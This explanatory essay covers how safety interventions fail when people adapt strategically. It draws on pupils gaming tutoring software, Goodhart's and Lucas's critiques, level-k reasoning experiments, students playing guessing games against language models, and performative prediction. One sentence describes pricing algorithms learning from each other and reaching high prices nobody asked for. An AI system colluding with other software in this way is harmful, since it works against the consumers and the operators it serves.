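# Safety interventions that assume humans do not reason strategically back

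## What it means to treat people as non-strategic

A safety intervention is a rule or behaviour that designers build into a system to reduce harm, such as a driverless car yielding to pedestrians or a chatbot refusing a dangerous request. Designers usually tune such rules on records of how people behaved before the rules existed. Some people later learn how the system responds and choose their actions accordingly. The protection may then weaken or fail, and occasionally it creates a new harm. Economists described this problem in the 1970s, and educational software has supplied some of the best-measured cases.

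### Pupils who game their tutor

Intelligent tutoring systems are programs that set pupils problems, mark each step and offer hints to those who get stuck. Pupils soon found shortcuts, which researchers call "gaming the system". Some clicked through the hints until the last one gave the answer. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 into the box, or ticked every checkbox, until the software marked something correct. Some tutors, such as the calculus program in Murray and VanLehn (2005), *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, also give help automatically after an error, so a pupil can make frivolous errors to get it.

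In 2004 Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, measured how common gaming the software was and how much the pupils who did it learned. They followed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14, in five classes at two suburban schools in the northeastern United States, through a two-lesson unit on scatterplots. An observer watched the pupils in a fixed order, each for 20 seconds from the corner of an eye, and sorted what the pupil was doing into one of six categories, including working, chatting off the subject and gaming. The study collected 563 observations, about eight per pupil. Every pupil also took a test before and after using the software.

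Gaming took up only 3% of the observed time, and observers saw 24% of the pupils do it at least once. Chatting took up 11% of the time but had no significant link with the final test score. Gaming's correlation with that score was −0.38, about as strong as the positive correlations for prior knowledge (0.32) and general academic achievement (0.36). The eight heaviest gamers, who had all started with low scores, averaged 44% on the final test. Baker and colleagues found that the 24 pupils who had started just as low, but whom nobody saw gaming, averaged 68%.

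The 24-point gap is large, but because one group had just eight pupils, it is only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The study is also correlational, so some of the shortfall may come from confusion, if pupils game on the steps they understand least. Boredom looks like a poor explanation, since the heavy gamers spent about as much time on other off-task behaviour (15%) as the pupils who never gamed (14%).

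The behaviour occurs across schools and programs. In *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*, Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) reported that 10 to 40% of students gamed at least some of the time in the systems researchers had studied. A retrospective by Baker, *Gaming the System*, traces the first report to 1973, when pupils worked at teletypes. Baker also recounts that students stopped gaming in a colleague's laboratory when she told them to, but in real classrooms they typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

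### Three assumptions that can fail separately

For a hint feature to work as its designers intend, pupils must keep behaving as they did before it existed. Their behaviour must also show what they want or need, so that a wrong answer means confusion and a request for help means a wish to understand. Finally, they must not anticipate the software by entering wrong answers to get hints.

Treating people as non-strategic can mean assuming that their behaviour stays the same, that they don't anticipate how a system will react, or that their behaviour shows what they need. These assumptions can fail separately, though they are easy to mistake for one because gaming breaks them all at once. A pupil who has leaned on hints for a year may have become worse at working alone without ever thinking about how the software reacts. A shy pupil who never asks for help gives a false picture of what he or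 she needs, and did so before the software arrived.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. If behaviour has shifted to a new level and settled there, newer data will fix the model. Newer data alone will not tell a designer which errors are honest. Where pupils anticipate the rule, any repair gives them a new rule to anticipate. The history of these tutors largely seems to fit this last case. Designers introduced multi-stage hints partly because pupils had overused a button that gave the answer, and pupils then clicked through the stages. Roll, Aleven and McLaren, in *The Help Tutor*, cite a study in which rapid consecutive help requests made up 30% of all student actions. Baker and colleagues warned of an "arms race".

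### Terms from game theory

A strategic person chooses actions partly based on how they expect a system or another person to respond. The pupil typing 1, 2, 3, 4 is strategic in this sense, which requires no malice or great cleverness. A person's best response is the action that works out best for them, given what they expect others to do.

An invented example shows how the remaining terms fit together. Suppose the designer of a tutor can make help quick or slow, and a pupil can try each problem or guess. The designer wants pupils to learn and not get stuck, while the pupil mostly wants to finish. Each cell of the table lists the designer's score first and the pupil's second.

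| | Pupil tries | Pupil guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick help** | 3, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Slow help** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A designer who looks only at old records, in which pupils try, will choose quick help and expect a score of 3. But the pupil's best response to quick help is to guess, which gives the pupil 3 instead of 2 and leaves the designer with 1. Quick help and guessing form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others. The designer can't do better by delaying help, because a guessing pupil who has to wait neither learns nor moves on, and the designer's score falls to 0.

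The designer can do better as a Stackelberg leader, a party that works out how others will respond to a rule and commits to it before they act. If the designer commits to slow help, the pupil's best response is to try, which gives the pupil 1 instead of 0 and the designer 2. The designer has to keep that commitment. Once the pupil is trying, switching to quick help would give the designer 3 instead of 2, but the pupil would then go back to guessing.

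Depth of modelling is how far a system's design accounts for people's responses. At depth 0 the designer treats behaviour as fixed, which is the mistake of relying on old records. At depth 1 the designer expects people to respond to the system, as the pupil does when the designer commits to slow help. At depth 2 the designer also expects people to anticipate how the system will respond to them. For example, a pupil might keep guessing today so that an adaptive tutor will class them as weak and help sooner tomorrow. Pupils might also anticipate the teacher's response. Many tutors hold pupils back until they have shown that they know a skill, but teachers told Baker and colleagues that they sometimes moved slow pupils on to keep them from falling behind the class. A pupil who counts on that can outwait a strict tutor. Depth of modelling describes the design, not how far ahead pupils really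 think, which economists study separately as level-k reasoning.

Murray and VanLehn tested something close to the switch from quick to slow help. They randomly assigned 60 students to two versions of their calculus tutor. One version asked students not to request help unless they really needed it, warned them of a substantial delay, and waited ten seconds before answering a request. These students asked for help 7.4 times on average, against 22.8 times in the ordinary version. They responded to the rule, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of being asked to limit their requests. Overall, they learned no more than the others. Among students with low initial scores, those with delayed help gained more (4.9 points out of 28, against 1.8), but the difference was only marginally significant.

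The tutor in this experiment also gave unrequested help, at random, about half the times a student selected a step or made an error. A rule designed at depth 1 had blocked one way of gaming the tutor, but a few students found another. They selected a step, cancelled it and selected it again until the free help appeared.

### Goodhart and Lucas

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government tries to rely on it for control. He had in mind his own estimate of how the amount of money people hold depends on incomes and interest rates. According to Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, the relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by paying better interest, and within a couple of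 years the equation for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, had broken down, though the equation for a narrower measure held up. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that such a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Similarly, pupils' errors are good evidence of confusion as long as pupils gain nothing by making them.

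Robert Lucas set out the general theory a year later in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. An economic model summarises the decision rules of people who were doing as well as they could under the policies of the time. A new policy changes which decisions are best, so people change their rules, and a simulation that keeps the old ones produces wrong predictions. In one of his examples, forecasters had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms believed it to be permanent. A firm that expects the credit to lapse will hurry to invest while it lasts, and Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could raise desired investment about seven times as much as the standard method implied. Adaptation made this policy stronger than forecast, so his argument does not imply that people always undo what a planner tries to do.

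### Three channels of adaptation to AI

In June 2026, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues made the same criticism of how developers train AI in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Developers train a language model on a fixed body of text, then tune it against a frozen reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges, and grade it on fixed tests. Nothing in this process reacts to the system, but the world does react after release, and the paper sorts these reactions into three channels.

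In the behavioural channel, individuals change what they do. Students reorganise their studying around an AI tutor, for example, and come to differ from the students in the tutor's data. In the institutional channel, organisations revise their rules and routines. When employers adopt software to screen job applications, recruiters adjust their criteria and personnel departments rewrite procedures to accommodate or counteract it. In the algorithmic channel, other software responds, as when pricing programs learn in response to one another and arrive at high prices that no designer asked for.

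The formal version starts from the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the system takes action a. Training treats P as fixed, but once developers deploy a policy π, people's responses to it change P to P<sub>π</sub>. The resulting loss in performance is J<sub>train</sub>(π) − J<sub>deploy</sub>(π), where J<sub>train</sub> is performance on historical data and J<sub>deploy</sub> is performance among people who have adapted. The field of performative prediction studies this problem for one-off predictions. Trivedi and colleagues sketch a proof that raising J<sub>train</sub> can lower J<sub>deploy</sub>.

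The proof holds only if other people's adaptations hurt the system's results by more than the direct improvement raises them. It therefore shows when the damage occurs, but not how often. The paper's behavioural evidence also consists largely of cases of lost skill. People who habitually navigate by GPS form weaker mental maps, and writers with a spell-checker pay less attention to spelling. These cases count against the assumption that behaviour stays the same, but they are not evidence that people anticipate anything.

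### Why designers still choose the simple model

A depth-0 model needs only records of past behaviour, which usually exist before the system does, while a depth-1 model needs evidence of how people respond to a rule that nobody has yet encountered. Designers can only guess at that response or run a trial. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of people and organisations involved. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that treating the others as fixed is the standard way to keep it manageable, and that for weak systems the loss may stay small. The simple model can also do well over short periods. Lucas, its best-known critic, thought that people usually adapt slowly, and he did not object to the short-term forecasts of the models he attacked.

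Some people do not adapt. Observers never saw 76% of the pupils in the 2004 study gaming. The true figure is probably lower, since they watched each pupil for less than three minutes in total, in eight glimpses of 20 seconds, but Baker and colleagues still concluded that only a minority gamed. They reasoned that making hints hard to get in order to stop the gamers would also hinder the many pupils who start out knowing little and use hints well. They preferred software that detects gaming as it happens and changes its behaviour only for those pupils. That is a sensible compromise, though pupils can also learn how the detector works.

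### Lost efficiency and lost safety

How much this matters depends on how much harm the adaptation does. A pupil who already understands scatterplots and clicks through the hints to finish early wastes some of the software's help and makes its records less accurate, but comes to no harm. The heavy gamers' scores rose from 8% on the first test to 44% on the second, while those of equally weak pupils who did not game rose from 7% to 68%. If gaming caused the difference, the heavy gamers missed a good part of the benefit. They were probably no worse off than if they had never used the tutor, although the study had no class without one for comparison.

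Judging a safety intervention requires comparing three levels of risk: the risk without it, the risk with it if people behaved as before, and the risk with it once people have adapted. If adaptation wastes time or money but leaves the risk where the designer expected, the intervention is only less efficient. If the risk rises but stays below its original level, people are safer than they were, but less safe than the designer promised. If the risk rises above its original level, the intervention endangers the people it was meant to protect. An average can hide this, because a rule may lower the risk for most people while raising it for the few who rely on it or try to get around it.

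Autopilot is an example of how the harm can arise without any strategy. Trivedi and colleagues note that pilots who rely heavily on it can lose some of their flying skill. This loss doesn't matter on an ordinary flight, but it becomes dangerous when the autopilot disconnects and the pilot has to fly by hand.

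## How many steps ahead people reason

A designer who expects people to respond to a system still has to judge how far ahead they will think. Economists have measured this since the 1990s, mostly with number games in which a player's single choice shows roughly how many steps of reasoning they took.

### The guessing game

In a game economists call a "beauty contest", everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The best number depends on what the others pick, so a player has to guess how they think.

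The level-k model sorts players by how many steps of this reasoning they take. Level-0 players do not think about the others. They pick at random or choose a number that looks natural, and their choices average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and so picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33.3 and so picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In general, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)<sup>k</sup>, which tends to 0 as k grows.

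Zero is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, and a player can reason to it without assuming anything about level 0. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7 and nobody has reason to pick a higher number. If everyone sees that, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument brings the limit down to zero. But picking zero makes sense only for a player who expects the others to reason all the way to zero too.

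### Expecting a mixture of levels

A level-3 player in this model believes that everyone else is at exactly level 2, which is implausible for a large group. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that each player expects a mix of all the lower levels. The share of people at level k follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e<sup>−τ</sup>τ<sup>k</sup>/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative shares of the levels below but assumes that no one else is at level k or above, so the player's belief about the share at a lower level h is f(h) divided by f(0) + … + f(k−1). The best response is two-thirds of the average that this belief implies.

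With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. They expect an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so they guess two-thirds of that, or 26.7. The table continues the calculation.

| Level | Share of people (τ = 1.5) | Choice in the level-k model | Choice in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
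| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models' predictions differ most for people who reason the most steps ahead. Their choices approach zero in the level-k model but level off just above 22 in the cognitive hierarchy model, because the whole population's average choice is about 33.5 and two-thirds of that is 22.3. Someone who understood this population perfectly would choose 22 and beat anyone who had reasoned all the way to zero.

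### What people choose the first time

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people who could not talk to each other. The winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks, about $13. Among the 67 people who played the two-thirds version, the average first-round choice was 36.7. Nobody picked zero, and only 6% picked a number below 10. Almost half the choices fell between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, close to the answers for levels 1 and 2, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. When Nagel changed the multiplier to one-half, choices clustered near 25 and 12.5, as expected if people start from 50 and reason one or two steps. The best choice in the two-thirds sessions would have been about 25, so level-2 players were close to optimal, while a player who chose the equilibrium of zero would have lost.

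Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of data from guessing games, some with other multipliers. The estimates of τ had a median of 1.3 and a mean of 1.6, but they varied widely from group to group. These are some of the results for the two-thirds game:

| Group | People | Mean choice | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the California Institute of Technology | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
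| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school pupils | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Readers who entered newspaper contests | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Training and self-selection probably explain much of the spread. The newspaper readers chose to enter and had time to think, and game theorists know the game. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of games, the median was 1.55 steps, and the middle half fell between about 1 and 2.2. Camerer and colleagues therefore proposed 1.5 as a default for predicting play in new games.

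That default has worked less well in new games than they hoped. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, had 4,500 people each play one of 1,500 newly generated games and compared several forecasts of their choices, including one from AI agents instructed to reason at various levels. The agents gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as the cognitive hierarchy model did, but only 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. The model seems to have done no better than the theory it was meant to improve on. One reason may be that many of the games had a choice that was best whatever the other player did. Equilibrium theory predicts that everyone makes that choice, while under the cognitive hierarchy model some people still choose at random.

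A group can end up close to equilibrium even when its members reason only a step or two ahead. In a market-entry game, players simultaneously decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. In experiments, about the right number enter, even though they can't coordinate. One explanation comes from the cognitive hierarchy model. Level-1 players expect half the others to enter at random, so they enter whenever there is room for more than half. Higher-level players enter when they expect too few others to do so and stay out when they expect too many, which brings the total close to capacity. The estimates of τ, the average number of steps players reason ahead, were only about 0.7 for these games.

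### Telling a level from a lucky number

A single choice is weak evidence of how someone thought. A player who picks 22 may be at level 2, or may have ruled out every number above 66.7, assumed the others would spread evenly over the rest, and taken two-thirds of the average, 33.3. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, distinguished between such rules by having 88 students play 16 different games. Each player had a range of permitted guesses and their own multiplier, and earned more the closer their guess came to that multiplier times their partner's guess.

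Suppose a player can guess from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 0.7, and the partner can guess from 300 to 900 with a multiplier of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the partner's guess to average 600 and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects the partner to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the midpoint of the player's own range, and guesses 273. The equilibrium guess is 210. Over 16 games, each rule produces its own sequence of guesses, which a player following another rule would be unlikely to match by chance.

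The students had a new partner for each game and learned no results while playing. In at least 7 of the 16 games, 43 of them made guesses that followed one rule exactly: 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3, and 8 the equilibrium. The other 45 were harder to classify, and after further tests Costa-Gomes and Crawford still left about a third of all the students unclassified. The result is unusually clear for the students they could classify, who understood the games and calculated correctly. Most of them missed the equilibrium because they had too simple a picture of their partner.

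Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein looked for a game that makes stepwise reasoning as easy as possible. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012), two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The natural starting point is 20, so a level 1 player asks for 19, a level 2 player for 18 and a level 3 player for 17. Of 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18 and 32% for 17. The other 20% asked for less, but they mostly described their choices as guesses, and only one student gave an argument with four steps.

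These students reasoned further than most people do in the guessing game, and then stopped abruptly. They were right to stop, given how often each number was chosen, because asking for 17 would have earned about 23 shekels on average and asking for 16 about 22.4. The price of each further step was not what held them back. Arad and Rubinstein gave 53 students a version in which every number below 20 cost the same three shekels, and 70% still chose 17, 18 or 19, most often 19. They concluded that people stop because they do not expect others to take more than two steps.

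### Reading the reasoning itself

All these studies infer people's thoughts from the numbers they chose. In August 2026, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues published a more direct test, *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method*, which repeats a method from 2014. They put 72 people at the University of Virginia into teams of two. Each person suggested a number and sent their team-mate one written message arguing for it. Each then made a final decision, and a computer picked one of the two decisions as the team's choice. Since the message was the only way to sway the team-mate, people had a reason to spell out their thinking.

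Research assistants first read the messages without the numbers and recorded the fewest steps of reasoning each one implied. In the two-thirds game, this minimum was zero for 13 people, one for 31 and two for 16, and the other 12 messages were too unclear to score. Nobody's message required three steps. The assistants then saw the numbers too and recorded the most steps that would fit, which was three or four for 12 people. Eleven people, or 15%, scored zero on both measures. The suggested numbers averaged 36.6, almost the same as the average Nagel had found three decades earlier.

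Three people recognised that zero was the equilibrium, but nobody suggested it. They could evidently reason further than they expected others to. The messages also cast some doubt on the usual assumption that unthinking players average 50. People who mentioned what such players would do put the average at 57.6. From there, level 1 would pick 38.4 and level 2 would pick 25.6, so a researcher who assumes 50 can easily misjudge someone's level.

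Estimates of how many people are at level 0 depend even more on how level-0 players are assumed to behave. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,553 choices from 366 two-player games. When they assumed that level-0 players choose at random, the estimated share at level 0 was 33%. They then replaced random choice with a neural network that could learn any rule of thumb, such as going for the highest possible payoff or the fairest outcome, but provably could not predict the other player's choice and respond to it. The estimated share rose above 70%. Models with no strategic players still fitted very badly, so some people do reason about others. But many choices that look like one imprecise step of strategic reasoning may come from a sensible rule of thumb that doesn't involve predicting what anyone else will do.

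### A level is not a fixed trait

If each person had a fixed level, a designer could measure it once and rely on it everywhere. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's results look encouraging because many students stuck to one rule through 16 games, but those games all had the same form. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) examined whether a person's level carries over from one kind of game to another. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it does so only to a limited extent, and experiments by other teams in 2024 and 2025 had similar results.

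Their own data support the same conclusion. Their 72 people also played a rearranged 11–20 game with ten boxes in a row, holding 19 down to 11 from left to right and then 20 at the right-hand end. A team won the bonus by picking the box just to the left of the other team's. Levels of reasoning judged from choices in this game were uncorrelated with those in the guessing game (−0.02). Levels judged from the messages had a weak positive correlation of about 0.26, just short of statistical significance. Part of the instability is therefore probably error in judging levels from choices, but someone's level in one game still predicts their level in the other poorly.

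The same people also reasoned less in the rearranged game. The assistants placed 31 of the 72 firmly at level 0, compared with 11 in the guessing game. A player who expects the other team to take 20 has to take 11, the number next to it, and give up nine points for a chance at the bonus. Most people took 19 or 20, and most of those who did said they wanted a safe payoff.

This fits a theory by Alaoui and Penta (2016), which Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) describe in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*. In the theory, a player weighs the benefit of reasoning further against the effort. The player's own depth of reasoning and their belief about the opponent's depth can both change with the stakes and with what they know about the opponent. Someone who can take five steps but thinks the others will stop at one will behave like a level-2 player. A person can therefore reason at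 least as deeply as their observed level, and that level can rise when there is more to gain.

Some evidence supports both parts of the theory. In a version of the guessing game with its equilibrium at 72, Camerer and colleagues found that raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimated number of steps of reasoning, though only 14 people played for the higher amount. On beliefs, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's levels varied less across games when they played robots whose level they knew. Much of the apparent change in a person's depth of reasoning may therefore come from changes in what they believe about their opponent.

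A study with little at stake can underestimate how many steps ahead people will reason when they face a safety intervention. A pupil who gains a few minutes by outwitting a tutor has less reason to think ahead than someone trying to get round a refusal or an age check.

### What repetition does

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the choices, the average and the winning number after each one. Choices fell steadily, and by the fourth round the medians in the four two-thirds sessions were 10, 3, 8 and 8. Measured from a starting point of 50, those medians would place the typical player between level 4 and level 7.

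Players were reasoning from a new starting point, the previous round's average, and not much more deeply than before. In the session where choices fell fastest, the first average was 37.7. Two steps down from there is 16.8, and the next median was 17. The second average was 20.2, two steps down is 9.0, and the next median was 9. Across all four sessions, two steps below the last average was the most common choice in every later round, and its share rose from 31% to 48%. The share taking three steps also grew, from 12% to 25%, so players may have begun to reason a little more deeply too. But Nagel found that a simpler rule accounted for about 73% of the changes. People who had gone too high relative to the last average aimed relatively lower next time, and people who had gone too low did the reverse.

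Practice may help people reason further ahead even without feedback. Wang and colleagues' participants played three guessing games in a row without learning any results in between. The number of participants whose messages showed at least two steps of reasoning rose from 16 to 24 to 30. The multiplier also changed from game to game, so practice may not explain the whole rise.

Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, had people play that game repeatedly and found little learning at best. This may be because of the game's structure. In the guessing game with a multiplier below one, players have a reason to go lower every round. In the 11–20 game, undercutting leads from 20 down to 11, but the best reply to 11 is 20 again, so experience doesn't move players steadily in one direction.

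Most of the estimates in this literature come from first encounters, and researchers often withhold feedback to keep learning out of the data. People who use a tutor or a chatbot every day are closer to players in the fourth round of Nagel's guessing game. A forecast based on 1.5 steps for first-time players would put the average guess at about 33, but after three rounds of feedback the typical guess was 10 or less. Depth measured in a first encounter therefore understates what experienced users will do, at least where experience keeps pushing them in the same direction. They don't need much foresight to do this. The few students who found a new way to get free help from Murray and VanLehn's tutor only had to notice what had worked the last time.

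### When the opponent is a language model

People's beliefs about an opponent can affect how they play even before they have any experience of it. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the two-thirds game for a prize of £3, once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half the students chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average, and the share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models.

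Barak and Costa-Gomes identified the best reasoners as students who met three conditions. They had to realize that zero can't lose in a two-player version of the game, where the lower number always wins. They also had to work out the winning number when told what the others had picked, and make choices that matched their own predictions about other people. This group made up 16.7% of the sample, and Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to its members. They chose 36% of the zeros played against the models, which is more than their share of the sample, but other students chose most of the zeros.

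The size of the shift is also uncertain. Every student faced people first and the models later, so some may have understood the game better by then. Without the one session that began with this game against people, the gap shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that increase becomes only marginally significant.

The students' explanations are more revealing than the averages. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said that the models would be able to reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although any number would have served for that if all three players had picked it. Both beliefs were wrong. The models in question were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, since long superseded, and each of them chose 50, the answer of a level-0 player. (How deeply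 newer models reason about people is a separate matter.)

The students won despite the mistake. With one choice of 0 and two of 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. A student who learned only the result would have taken the win as proof that the models had reasoned well. Had the models chosen 20 and 50, the target would have been 15.6, and a student who chose 0 because of the same belief would have lost the prize to the model that chose 20.

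## When a deployed model changes the behaviour it predicts

When people adapt to a model, its designers usually retrain it on newer data. But people will adapt to the new model too, and the data will shift again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles and how good the resulting model is. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely.

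Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In a review also called *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can be accurate even if it changes the outcome. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, then a graph of outcome against forecast runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge. It must therefore meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. An accurate forecast may still have bad consequences.

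### A margin that invites intrusion

In an invented example, a warehouse robot drives in a lane beside a walkway, and people sometimes step over the line. The robot's designer tries to set its safety margin on that side, θ centimetres, equal to z, the distance people step over. People notice that the robot keeps clear of them, so they step further over as the margin grows: z = 10 + 0.5θ.

The designer's loss is ½(θ − z)² + 2z. The first term is for the mismatch between the robot's margin, θ, and how far people step into the lane, z. A robot with too narrow a margin has to brake hard, and one with too wide a margin blocks other traffic. The second term is for the danger to people, which increases the further they step into the lane.

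Everyone in this warehouse behaves alike, so each margin produces a single value of z. Real behaviour varies, and the general theory therefore uses D(θ), the distribution of data that results when designers deploy a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

For the robot this works out at 38 + (θ − 16)²/8, so the best margin is 16 cm.

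Repeated retraining goes about it differently. In each round the designer picks the model with the lowest loss on the latest data, as if those data would stay the same:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

If z is fixed, the best margin is simply z. Starting with no margin, the designer gets these results:

| Round | Margin (cm) | Resulting intrusion (cm) | Loss |
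|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 38.9 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 40 |

From round 3 onwards, each retraining raises the loss. The model still seems to be steadily improving, because the gap between margin and intrusion halves every round.

### Stable and optimal models

A margin of 20 cm is performatively stable, which means it best fits the data its own deployment produces. People step 20 cm over the line, the robot leaves 20 cm, and retraining gives the same margin again. A margin of 16 cm is performatively optimal, which means it has the lowest loss once its effect on behaviour is counted. At that margin, people step 18 cm over the line and the loss is 38.

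The optimal margin, 16 cm, looks too small in the data collected while it is in use. A designer who sees people step 18 cm past a 16 cm margin will want to widen it to 18 cm, expecting the loss to fall from 38 to 36. But once the robot leaves 18 cm, people step 19 cm over and the loss rises to 38.5.

Retraining misses the optimum because it doesn't account for the harm intrusions cause. The loss includes that harm as the term 2z, but no choice of margin can change intrusions that have already happened, so the term has no effect on which margin fits the old data best. If the designer cared only about matching the margin to the intrusion, 20 would be optimal as well as stable. But a safety system is meant to reduce harm, and accurate prediction is only a means to that.

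*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, since the model and people's behaviour are each a response to the other. It matches an optimal model to the choice of a Stackelberg leader. In the earlier tutoring example, the stable outcome was that the tutor helped quickly and pupils guessed, and the designer did better by committing to slow help.

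Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never count against it. A designer can check whether a model is stable by collecting current data and seeing whether any other model fits better. It is harder to check whether a model is optimal, because data gathered under one model generally don't show how people would behave under another. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect the outcome, but also that accurate predictions are often undesirable. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a safety system is doing what it should.

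### When retraining settles

Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. Strong convexity, γ, sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so for how firmly a given set of data determines the best model.

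Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, and because the loss curves by at least γ, the best model moves by at most εβ/γ. The condition keeps this ratio below 1, so each round's change is smaller than the last. After t rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)<sup>t</sup> times the initial distance. For the robot, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance from 20 halves every round.

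Now suppose people react more strongly, so that z = 10 + 1.2θ. Retraining from 0 gives margins of 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. The equation's stable solution is −50, which makes no sense as a margin, and retraining moves away from it. If the lane has room for a margin of only 50 cm, the designer will reach that limit and stay there, because people then step 70 cm over the line and the widest margin available looks best on the data. This margin is stable, but it is the worst one allowed, with a loss of 340 compared with 70 for no margin.

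Retraining can converge to such a bad result even when people react less strongly. In one example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, so retraining is certain to converge, but it converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. This limit is useful only if L is small. For the original robot, with margins between 0 and 20 cm, L is 22 and the limit is 22 cm, which is wider than the whole range, while the actual gap is 4 cm.

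Retraining can also make the model swing between two extremes forever, however weakly people react, if the loss is not strongly convex. The same can happen if behaviour jumps at a cutoff. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that cutoffs are common in practice. Schools, for example, often give extra support to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, so a tiny change in the model can change whether a pupil gets that support.

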